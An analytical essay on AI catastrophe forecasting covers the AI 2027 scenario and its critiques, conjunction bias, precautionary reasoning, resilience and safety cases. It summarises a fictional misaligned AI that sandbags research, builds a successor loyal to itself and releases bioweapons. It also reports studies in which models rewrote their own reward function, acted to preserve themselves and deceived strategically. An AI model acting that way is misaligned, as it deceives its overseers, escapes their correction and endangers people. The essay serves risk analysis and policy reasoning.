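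AI 2027 begins in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants and splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, a leading company pauses long enough to build AI that stays under human control. Appendices give forecasts of computing power, security, the speed of progress and the goals AI systems might have.

### Forecast, illustration or warning?

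On the AI 2027 website, the authors call the story their "best guess" and say that their goal is predictive accuracy, but also that it depicts one of many possible futures. On Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo said it was the future that seemed most likely to them, and that the real one would probably differ in many ways. The AI Futures Project also gives the more modest aim of describing a plausible path to superintelligence, because very few people had tried to. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that a story can feel more pressing to a wide audience than an abstract argument. So the story is partly a warning too, although the authors deny that it is an exhortation.

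If the story illustrates how a catastrophe could happen, its dates can be wrong, but it must be possible for all its steps to occur together. If it is a warning, we should ask whether the danger was real and whether people could do something about it. A warning that people heed may never come true, so the absence of a disaster wouldn't show that the warning was mistaken.

If it is a prediction, we can compare it with events, but we first have to know what "most likely" means. Lifland points out that a story built from the most likely event in each month would be too quiet. Suppose that some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, but over five years the chance of at least one such event is:

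1 − 0.97^60 ≈ 84%

The most likely sequence of months contains no strange events, but it has only a 16% chance of occurring. Lifland said the team tried to avoid this problem and probably should have included more strange events. The drawback of including them is that any particular strange event is unlikely and therefore easy to mock.

The year in the title raises a similar problem. When the story came out, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less can call it the most likely year and still think human-level AI probably won't arrive then. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that journalists wrote as if the authors had been confident about 2027. The objection is reasonable, although the title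 *AI 2027* makes that mistake easy.

### From automated coding to human extinction

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its systems let it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. In February 2027, China steals one of its models, which tightens the race between the two countries. In March, OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the best human programmer's work faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. By September, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

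Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where somebody could check it. It secretly holds back some of the research that might expose it. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this but no proof, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

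In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people, and the successor becomes a trusted adviser to the government. An arms race with China gives both countries' AI systems factories and robots. In 2029, the two systems propose a peace treaty that replaces them with a joint successor, which in fact serves only their interests. In mid-2030, the joint successor releases biological weapons to get people out of its way.

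The links in this chain have very different support.

| Link | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research until the end of 2026 | Extrapolated data on computing power, algorithms and benchmarks |
| A superhuman coder in March 2027 | Extrapolated data, plus judgment about how the trend will bend and how far it must go |
| Superintelligence by December 2027 | Judgment about how long human researchers would need, and how much AI would speed them up |
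| Agent-4 wants knowledge, influence and survival | Judgment, made specific for the sake of the story |
| China steals the model, and the committee votes 6–4 | Narrative choice, informed by judgment about the race |
| The AI wins the government's trust and gains control | Judgment about systems that nobody has observed |
| The sham treaty and the biological weapons | Narrative choice |

AI 2027 calls its forecast to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, and says that the climb to superintelligence during 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster or slower. It compares predicting the strategy of such systems after October 2027 to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In the interview, Lifland recalled giving the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

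If the exact race story requires those goals, and they have at most a 20% chance, it can't be more than 20% likely even if everything else in it is certain. An AI takeover could still be more likely than that, because systems with other goals might also take over.

A narrative choice matters only if the outcome depends on it. Lifland thinks that human extinction is overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AI systems that run everything, and that biological weapons are just one way it could happen. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that killing everyone with biological weapons is far from a "slam-dunk" if the defenders also have powerful AI. Kokotajlo replied in the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending nobody learns to make AI loyal to anyone, or at least not in time. The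 defenders would therefore have no trustworthy AI.

This is a good answer within the story, but it makes the last step depend on all the earlier, uncertain ones. Even if Buterin is right about biological weapons, people might survive and still permanently lose control of the future, which would also be a catastrophic AI failure.

### The model behind the date

AI 2027's forecast of a superhuman coder starts from METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI systems can complete. The most detailed criticism of the forecast is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal.

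In the simpler of the two original models, the forecasters put roughly 40% of their probability on a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1, and so on. These periods form a geometric series:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + ... = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite before 2030, whatever its starting length. The model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes, but a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would also become infinite after 45 months.

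A formula that breaks down eventually may still be a fair approximation for a year or two, as titotal accepts. The more serious objection is that other curves fit the data about as well. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the only 11 data points available, and both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. In a larger set of six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, the predicted arrival of superhuman coders ranged from within a year to never.

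The critique also found that a graph the forecasters had shared to illustrate their forecast didn't come from the model. In the second, preferred model, the write-up fitted a curve to scores on a set of research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they would correct several mistakes, and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They agreed that the graph was not representative. But they defended using judgment where data don't exist, arguing that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it would make a forecast worse. They also defended the accelerating curve, because they think going from tasks that take 100 years to tasks that take 1,000 probably requires fewer new skills than going from one day to ten. In an updated version of the model, the median dates for superhuman coders were 2029 and 2030, but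 the chance of their arriving by the end of 2027 was still 25–40%.

Both sides seem to be partly right. The critique doesn't show that 2027 was an unreasonable guess, and a forecaster who refuses to guess can't say anything about the years that matter. But if the answer depends mostly on a curve that the forecasters chose because it felt plausible, the simulation adds little evidence to their intuitions. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned the parameters towards his existing beliefs to some extent. One commenter defended the model as a check that the forecasters' worldview didn't contradict known trends. That is a fair description of what the model can do, but most readers would take more than that from a page of probability graphs.

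### Grading the first year

The authors wanted people to be able to check their work later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo did so themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. The overall figure was about 65%.

That figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. In the story, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Most of the descriptive predictions held up, though some had already come true when the authors made them. The race between American companies was closer than in the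 story, and the leader was at most two months ahead instead of three to nine.

The average also depends on how one groups the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. For time horizons, progress was 104% as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 66% as fast as in the faulty graph that titotal had criticised.

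One of the worst grades was for how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project said this was largely because it now thinks it overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Overestimating the starting point is an error, but a different one from predicting growth that didn't happen.

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the grade to adjust the dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than within 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This adjustment is sensible if reality is following the same path more slowly, but the grade can't show that it is, because a path to a different outcome could produce the same grade so far.

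A good grade on the early steps is even less informative about the ending. The two endings share every event up to October 2027, so a perfect score until then couldn't favour extinction over the slowdown. To learn anything about the ending from the early steps, we need predictions that are more likely to come true if the catastrophic path is right than if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(grade | path right) / P(grade | path wrong)

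Suppose someone gives the catastrophic path a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If a good grade has an 80% chance on that path and a 60% chance otherwise, then a good grade raises the odds by a third, which brings the probability to only about 13%.

Many people who reject AI 2027's ending would also have predicted its early steps. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Benchmark scores are also weak evidence about the goals of AI systems. As a reader commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes properly wrong.

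Some predictions in the middle of the story would be more informative. AI 2027 forecasts that by April 2027 it will be worthwhile for leading systems to reason in a form that people can't read. It also says that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be significantly more optimistic. The forecast concerns a condition that the ending depends on, so its success or failure should count for more than another year of revenue figures.

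### Why detail is persuasive

Adding details to a story can make it less likely to come true, but never more likely. Yet details often make a story more believable, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982, they questioned 115 participants at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States that year.

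An invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, since relations are suspended in both cases. Yet the forecasters' geometric mean estimate was 0.47% for the two together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. An invasion gives the suspension a cause, so the forecasters could see how relations might come to be suspended.

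*AI 2027* supplies causes of this kind throughout. For example, China steals the model, which tightens the race and makes the committee reluctant to stop. A reader may come away thinking this story is more likely than they had previously thought any AI takeover was. They should then either lower their estimate for the story or raise their estimate for takeover in general.

We can't tell from the experiment which to do. The forecasters who considered only the suspension may have given too low a figure because they didn't think of Poland. Later research supports this possibility. For *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up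 to 73%. Dividing an event into the ways it can happen makes it seem more likely.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had earlier found something similar with fault trees. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with some of the main branches removed. People should have moved the probability of the missing branches to "all other problems", but moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

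So the conjunction fallacy is the main danger for a single story like *AI 2027* or the one about Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers find the story more credible because of its details, when each detail should make them more doubtful. The main danger for a general argument is the unpacking effect. Listeners who hear only that AI could permanently disempower humanity may underestimate the probability, because few of the ways it could happen come to mind. If the speaker lists twenty ways, they may overestimate it, as the homeowner overestimated the risk of fire by adding up ten unlikely causes.

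### What a future history is good for

Writing several stories from the same starting point helps protect against both errors. *AI 2027* offered prizes for alternatives, and the AI Futures Project's blog later published one, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind, which is closer to what happened in 2025. Comparing the variants helps show which details the outcome depends on.

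Writing the story can also reveal a conflict between conditions that seemed fine separately. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act as companies and governments, and these forced them to be more concrete than in ordinary discussions. They also tried for a while to write a good ending that would work even if solving alignment took much longer than a few months, but Lifland said they couldn't find realistic political assumptions that would allow such a long pause. Their slowdown ending therefore depends on a short pause being enough to solve alignment.

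That failure is some evidence that a long pause and an intense race are incompatible, though other writers might have succeeded. It is also more useful than the date of the fictional committee's vote, because anyone who disagrees knows they need to supply a believable account of how the United States and China would stop for long enough.

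## When is a possible catastrophe a reason to act?

If nobody can agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is, showing that it is possible does not seem enough to justify acting to prevent it, because almost anything we do could lead to disaster by some route, and so could doing nothing.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, called this kind of reasoning a "mere possibility argument". He was writing about nanotechnology, which critics feared might lead to mind-control implants or to self-replicating machines that would replace us. In its negative form, the argument is:

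A can lead to B.
B should not happen.
Therefore, we should not do A.

Enthusiasts used a positive form, in which we must develop nanotechnology because it could cure major diseases.

The mere possibility of a catastrophe is sometimes a good reason to act. In one of Hansson's examples, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and is about to point it at himself and pull the trigger as a joke. Someone tells him to stop because it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down.

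Suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because the devices might be toxic after years of use. This is possible too, but the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. Patients might therefore lose a great deal if the research stopped, whereas the visitor loses nothing by putting down the pistol.

Hansson's main worry was that we can invent an unlimited number of these arguments. For example, almost any action might start a social conflict that eventually leads to war. But this is equally true of the alternatives, so it gives us no reason to choose one over another.

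### Two tests

Hansson proposed two tests for such arguments. To apply the test of alternative effects, we check whether the same action could also have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. For example, armies might use insect-sized flying robots to attack each other, but they might also use them to gather intelligence, which could make war less likely.

We apply the test of alternative causes by checking whether the bad outcome, or another just as bad, is equally plausible if we don't take the action. Some people objected to nanotechnology because it might widen the gap between those who have access to it and those who don't. Hansson answered that any useful new technology could do this, including whichever ones we funded instead.

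If a mere possibility argument fails one of these tests, it doesn't follow that we should do the opposite. When the possible good and the possible harm are equally important, they only cancel out. We also can't use the tests to ignore better evidence. A smoker can't dismiss the danger of cigarettes by saying that eggs might kill him too, because scientists have shown that smoking kills about half of smokers early.

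### Both sides of a pause

Hansson's tests are easy to apply to a pause in AI development, though he didn't discuss AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote a 2023 call for a six-month pause by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation. The institute warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". As a mere possibility argument, the case for a pause is that training more capable systems can lead to a loss of human control, which should not happen, so we should stop training them.

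The test of alternative effects requires us to consider that more capable systems might also prevent a catastrophe. They might find dangerous software flaws before criminals do, or help design a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic.

The test of alternative causes requires us to consider that a pause might itself lead to a loss of control. If only the careful developers stop, a careless one may be the first to build a dangerous system. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a related concern, that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

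The argument "a pause can lead to catastrophe, so we should not pause" also relies on a mere possibility, so it does not justify continuing development either. A pause could give researchers time to learn how to control these systems. Even without a pause, a careless developer might build one first, since everyone in a race has a reason to skimp on safety.

Since both sides can point to what could happen, each has to make more specific claims to win the argument. Supporters might propose a pause that covers every developer with enough chips, and explain how inspectors would check it. Opponents might show that the careless developers are only four months behind, so a six-month pause would be long enough for them to take the lead. Evidence could support or undermine either claim.

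Hansson also warned against considering only the possibilities that somebody has already described, and against picking those that suit our existing opinions. There are far more vivid stories about AI takeovers than about pauses that go wrong, but this reflects what people like to write and is little evidence of which is more likely.

### Pascal's mugging

One way to judge whether a possible catastrophe is a reason to act is to estimate its probability and multiply that by the harm it would cause. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Reducing this chance to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore be well worth preventing.

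However, the same method seems to let anyone rob us by making a large enough threat. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill a trillion people in another universe. You think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth. That is still 1,000 expected deaths, which is surely worse than losing a wallet. If you lower your estimate to one in a quadrillion, he can raise the number of victims to a quintillion, which again gives 1,000 expected deaths. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a good enough reason to believe in God.

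One answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but small risks add up. If each car journey has a one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian, a driver might reasonably ignore the risk, but a country whose people make a billion journeys should expect 100 deaths. Another answer is that the mugger's story should become less believable as the number of victims grows. This seems right, although it is hard to say how quickly it should become less believable.

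Hansson's tests suggest a third answer. Some other stranger might kill a trillion people if you *do* hand over your wallet, and you have no more reason to believe in one stranger than in the other. This answer works against a mugger who offers no evidence, but not when the evidence favours one side.

Concern about AI is a case of Pascal's mugging if someone argues that we must act even on a one in a trillion chance of catastrophe because the whole future is at stake. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is too high to count as Pascal's mugging, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. If his estimate is wrong, the problem is the evidence for it, not the use of small probabilities. Still, a 5% chance of catastrophe doesn't justify every measure against it, because a particular measure might have only a one in a trillion chance of helping.

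Others reject the estimates altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI risk have no basis comparable to the records insurers use to set prices. If they are right, we need a way to decide that doesn't rely on such estimates.

### Precaution and plausible mechanisms

Precautionary principles are meant for cases where a catastrophe is possible but not certain. The best known, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

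Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a dilemma that critics pose for precautionary principles. If such a principle means only that we needn't be certain before we act, it is trivial, since no reasonable person disagrees. If it means that we must take precautions against every plausible and serious hazard, it contradicts itself, because precautions can be hazardous too.

Defenders of the precautionary principle don't usually think that any imaginable harm is enough to justify action. *Precautionary principle* (2019) quotes the European Commission's guidance, which requires "reasonable grounds for concern" and a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. Under this guidance, regulators should also review their measures as new data come in. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* quotes a version considered by Steel, which applies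 when there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity can lead to a catastrophe. Pascal's mugger doesn't meet this condition, because he offers no mechanism. The condition also requires more than what Betz calls an unverified possibility, since there must be some reason to think that the mechanism would work.

But Steel points out that a threshold for evidence doesn't remove the contradiction, because the evidence that the precaution itself does harm might pass the same threshold. For example, giving antibiotics to every surgical patient prevents infections but can also produce resistant bacteria.

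Steel's solution begins by dividing any version of the principle into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. We can adjust each part to the case, but a version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Among the precautions that pass this test, we should prefer the less costly ones.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes how Steel applies the precautionary principle to a carbon tax. He argues that climate change could be catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective tax would cost an estimated 1–3.5% of the world's output by 2050, which is large but not catastrophic. The principle can therefore support the tax without also ruling it out.

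A principle that we should stop any activity that could plausibly lead to catastrophe does not always support a pause in AI development. If a pause could plausibly let a careless developer build a dangerous system first, the principle rules out both continued development and the pause. We would then need a different precaution, such as better isolation of systems during tests. But if no careless developer has enough chips to catch up, the principle may support a pause.

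The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested starting with easier cases. He said we should guard against the worst outcome if we know nothing about the probabilities, the precaution is certain to work and requires little sacrifice, and any alternative might end in catastrophe. The pistol fits this description almost perfectly. Steel objects that hardly anyone disputes such cases, so they don't help us decide what to do when a precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail, and both are true of a pause.

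A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that Steel never says clearly what counts as a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. This matters for a pause, because a small loss of economic growth isn't a catastrophe, but delaying a cancer treatment that would have saved a million people might be. Someone who counts that delay as a catastrophe may find that the principle recommends against the pause.

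### A plausibility standard in use

The review by Uuk and colleagues is the most detailed attempt so far to work out how we can tell whether a mechanism is plausible in the case of AI. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They say it occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and they concentrate on systems that seek power and resist correction. This definition is broader than a permanent loss of human control over the future, since developers might lose control of a system and then regain it.

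Three of the authors scored each study on whether it really measured the property in question, whether it covered all the important aspects of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" scores made the evidence strong, and fewer made it weak:

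| | Evidence for the property | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| **Weak** | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| **Very weak** | Speculative | Speculative |

They then combined the studies of each property. They also worked out what a stricter and a more generous scorer might have concluded, to see how much their conclusions depended on their own strictness.

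| Property | Studies for / against | Judgment | Stricter scorer | More generous scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training but not later use) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
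| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

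The same label can cover quite different evidence. In one study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training didn't eliminate it. In a study of self-preservation, researchers put 16 models in invented crises where the only way to protect their goals was to do something harmful. The models might have been trying to survive, or just solving the problem they were given.

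Situational awareness is the only property on which a different scorer could reverse the judgment. A model that recognises a test may understand its situation, or it may have seen the test in its training data. The strongest study, which handled this problem best, found evidence against situational awareness.

In most cases, a study's label shows little more than whether the study found the property. About 79% of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution". A study that mostly gets this rating, and none worse, counts as weakly plausible evidence if it finds the property and weakly implausible evidence if it doesn't. All three scorers agreed on 60% of the scores. They are all affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for the pause, but they published their rules and individual ratings so that others can check them.

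Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should let an AI system escape onto the internet to find out whether it can. A stronger verdict could still be possible without such a test, because their rules require only two "reasonable" scores out of three. The strongest study of situational awareness reached "highly implausible" with only a cautious score for realism, and a positive study could reach "highly plausible" in the same way.

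They conclude that weak plausibility justifies more monitoring, independent testing and incident reporting, but not taking resources away from risks with better evidence. This seems proportionate. However, their evidence is about properties that might contribute to a loss of control, and it doesn't show how a system with those properties would go on to cause a catastrophe.

### How concrete does the path have to be?

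In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) think this gap is typical. They complain that AI safety researchers concentrate on showing that a catastrophe is conceivable, "not on furnishing action-relevant guidance". In their view, such accounts suggest that we could wait for clearer signs of danger, unless AI takes off abruptly. Bareis and colleagues make a similar criticism after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, in which they found many bold claims with little support. They want less attention to the worst imaginable consequences and more to how people build and use AI.

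Dubber and Lazar, who don't advise waiting, describe a more specific danger, that a state will build an AI agent to carry out cyberattacks by itself and then lose control of it. This wouldn't require a superintelligence. States would have reason to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening them can coerce or deter an enemy. A runaway tank eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software doesn't need either and can copy itself.

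The path is incomplete. When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anybody had deployed such an agent, and they considered its ability to make all the decisions in an operation the weakest step. But their account does suggest keeping these agents away from rogue groups, researching defences against them, and making sure that essential services can run without computers. The claim that a superintelligence would find a way to kill us gives a water company, for example, no guidance on what precautions to take.

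The complaint seems fair about arguments like the chess analogy, but a demand for a concrete path to catastrophe can go too far. A town needs to order its first fire engine before its first fire, and it can do so without knowing which house will burn. Uuk and colleagues similarly argue that the lack of a demonstrated catastrophe doesn't mean we have plenty of time. They think safety research is unlikely to keep up without deliberate effort, because capabilities research gets far more money, moves faster and meets fewer institutional obstacles.

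History may support precaution. Steel argues that too little precaution has caused serious harm in many cases, while too much has blocked or delayed a useful technology in relatively few. This record is probably somewhat biased, since the victims of a harmful chemical are easier to count than the people an abandoned drug would have saved. There are also options between acting on any conceivable danger and waiting for proof. The European Environment Agency discusses using different strengths of evidence for different purposes. Evidence strong enough to justify buying a fire engine may be too weak to justify evacuating the town.

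### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would be worth taking however likely a catastrophe is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks and treat reducing uncertainty as an important policy goal in itself. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

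They include four kinds of measure:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and political abilities that good defences require
- doing things that help however AI develops
- taking some measures that make sense only if AI stays under human control.

Suppose a water company trains its staff to run the pumps by hand. The training helps if a rogue AI or criminals attack the computers, or if a software update goes wrong. A manager who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% and one who thinks it is 0.01% could both vote for it.

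Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. The disagreement is partly about which necessary condition to attack. Nonproliferation targets a condition shared by many routes to catastrophe, but it offers no further protection if the dangerous system leaks. Resilience makes the later steps harder on many routes but doesn't completely block any route.

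People who disagree about the nature of AI can still support resilience. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. The Knight First Amendment Institute says governments have been slow to invest in resilience, partly because it depends on better ordinary policymaking and partly because intervening in AI companies is easier to justify than intervening in society at large.

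A government still has to consider probabilities when deciding how much to spend on resilience, and the manager who believes in a 20% chance of catastrophe will want to spend more. A more serious problem is that manual pumps won't help much against a superintelligence that can get its way by other means, and measures that depend on humans keeping control of AI won't help if they lose it. Someone who expects such a system soon may agree that resilience is worthwhile but still think it doesn't address the main danger.

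### Cheap measures and costly ones

Responses to a possible catastrophe can be as different as a rule, expiring after two years, that requires developers to report whenever a system evades their control, and a permanent worldwide ban on training more capable systems.

The bare possibility of a catastrophe could be enough to justify the reporting rule, as it was enough to justify putting down the pistol. The rule imposes little burden, and it is hard to think of a disaster it would cause. But there must be some reason to expect the reports to help, since many such rules against imaginary dangers would together be a large burden. Bare possibility can't justify the ban, because a ban could also lead to disaster. For example, enforcing it against an unwilling nuclear power might start a war.

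Expected value gives a more precise comparison. If p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, r the share of that chance a measure removes, L the loss and C the yearly cost of the measure, then the measure is worth taking when:

p × r × L > C

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the reporting rule costs $10 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile when p is above 0.01%. If the ban costs $100 billion a year and removes half the risk, it is worthwhile only when p is above 20%. A worse catastrophe would lower both thresholds, but the ban's would still be 2,000 times as high. These figures are invented, and the ban might look better or worse with others. But people who disagree widely about p could agree on the reporting rule.

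A precautionary principle like Steel's may justify the reporting rule even if there is only weak evidence of a plausible mechanism. To justify the ban, we would need a plausible mechanism by which AI development leads to catastrophe, and we would also have to show that the same principle doesn't rule out the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor could support the rule because it reduces uncertainty, but the ban is the sort of drastic measure they oppose.

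Assa (2026), in *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, makes a related distinction for institutions that manage risk. Some decisions, such as certifying a system, require knowledge the institution can vouch for. Others require only a "working commitment", a disciplined choice to act on a claim while the evidence is incomplete. Such a commitment can justify monitoring, stress tests or temporary restrictions.

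It is easier to act on weak evidence when we can undo the measure later. If the reporting rule turns out to be pointless, it will expire and we will have lost little. But an AI catastrophe may be impossible to undo, so someone who expects little warning has a reason to accept stronger measures on weaker evidence. It also isn't always obvious which measures we can undo. A six-month pause ends by itself, but if a careless developer takes the lead in that time, ending the pause won't reverse that.

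## What must be shown to call an AI system safe?

So far the burden of proof has been on people who warn of a catastrophe. When a developer calls its system safe, the developer takes on a heavy burden of proof instead.

Suppose the owner of a swimming pool says that no toddler can get in. This is a claim about every way in, so a neighbour can refute it by finding one gap in the fence, without showing that any toddler will come through it. If she claimed that a toddler will drown there, she would have to show a set of conditions that are together sufficient for it, including a child who wanders over while nobody is watching.

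Likewise, let p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ be all the paths by which an AI system might cause a catastrophe, with ◇ again meaning "it is possible that". The claim that the system cannot cause one is:

not ◇p₁ and not ◇p₂ and ... and not ◇pₙ

A claim that an AI system is safe is false if even one path to catastrophe is possible. A scenario can therefore refute the claim even when it is much too weak to support a forecast, but it has to describe a real possibility. If a pool owner says his fence is secure, replying that there might be a gap somewhere doesn't refute him, although it is a fair reason to ask whether he has checked the whole fence. Failure to prove that a system is safe also doesn't show that it will cause a catastrophe.

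*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls this an "evidence-of-absence problem". Testing alone is a slow way to get such evidence. If a system fails each trial with probability p, it passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so we need about 3/p trials without a failure to be fairly confident that the failure rate is below p.

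Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To establish this rate from test flights alone, engineers would need about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of flying without such a failure. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because nobody has comparable data for AI. He adds that capable AI systems can face so many different situations that no finite set of tests could cover them.

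### Safety cases

One response, borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, is to write a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The argument doesn't have to show that catastrophe is impossible, so a critic can't refute it just by pointing to a very unlikely path to one. What counts as acceptable also depends on the system's benefits, and the argument depends on how people will use the system. The safety case for a system that anyone can download has to cover risks further into the future than the case for one its developer can switch off.

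*Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the main kinds of argument with a robber who might steal a diamond. We might argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is a baby (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm has assured us that it is (deference).

The inability argument is the simplest. It turns a necessary condition of the harm into a reason to think the harm won't happen:

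1. To cause the harm, the system would need a certain capability.
2. If it had that capability, it would pass certain tests.
3. It fails the tests.
4. Nothing will give it the capability while it is in use.

Therefore, it can't cause the harm.

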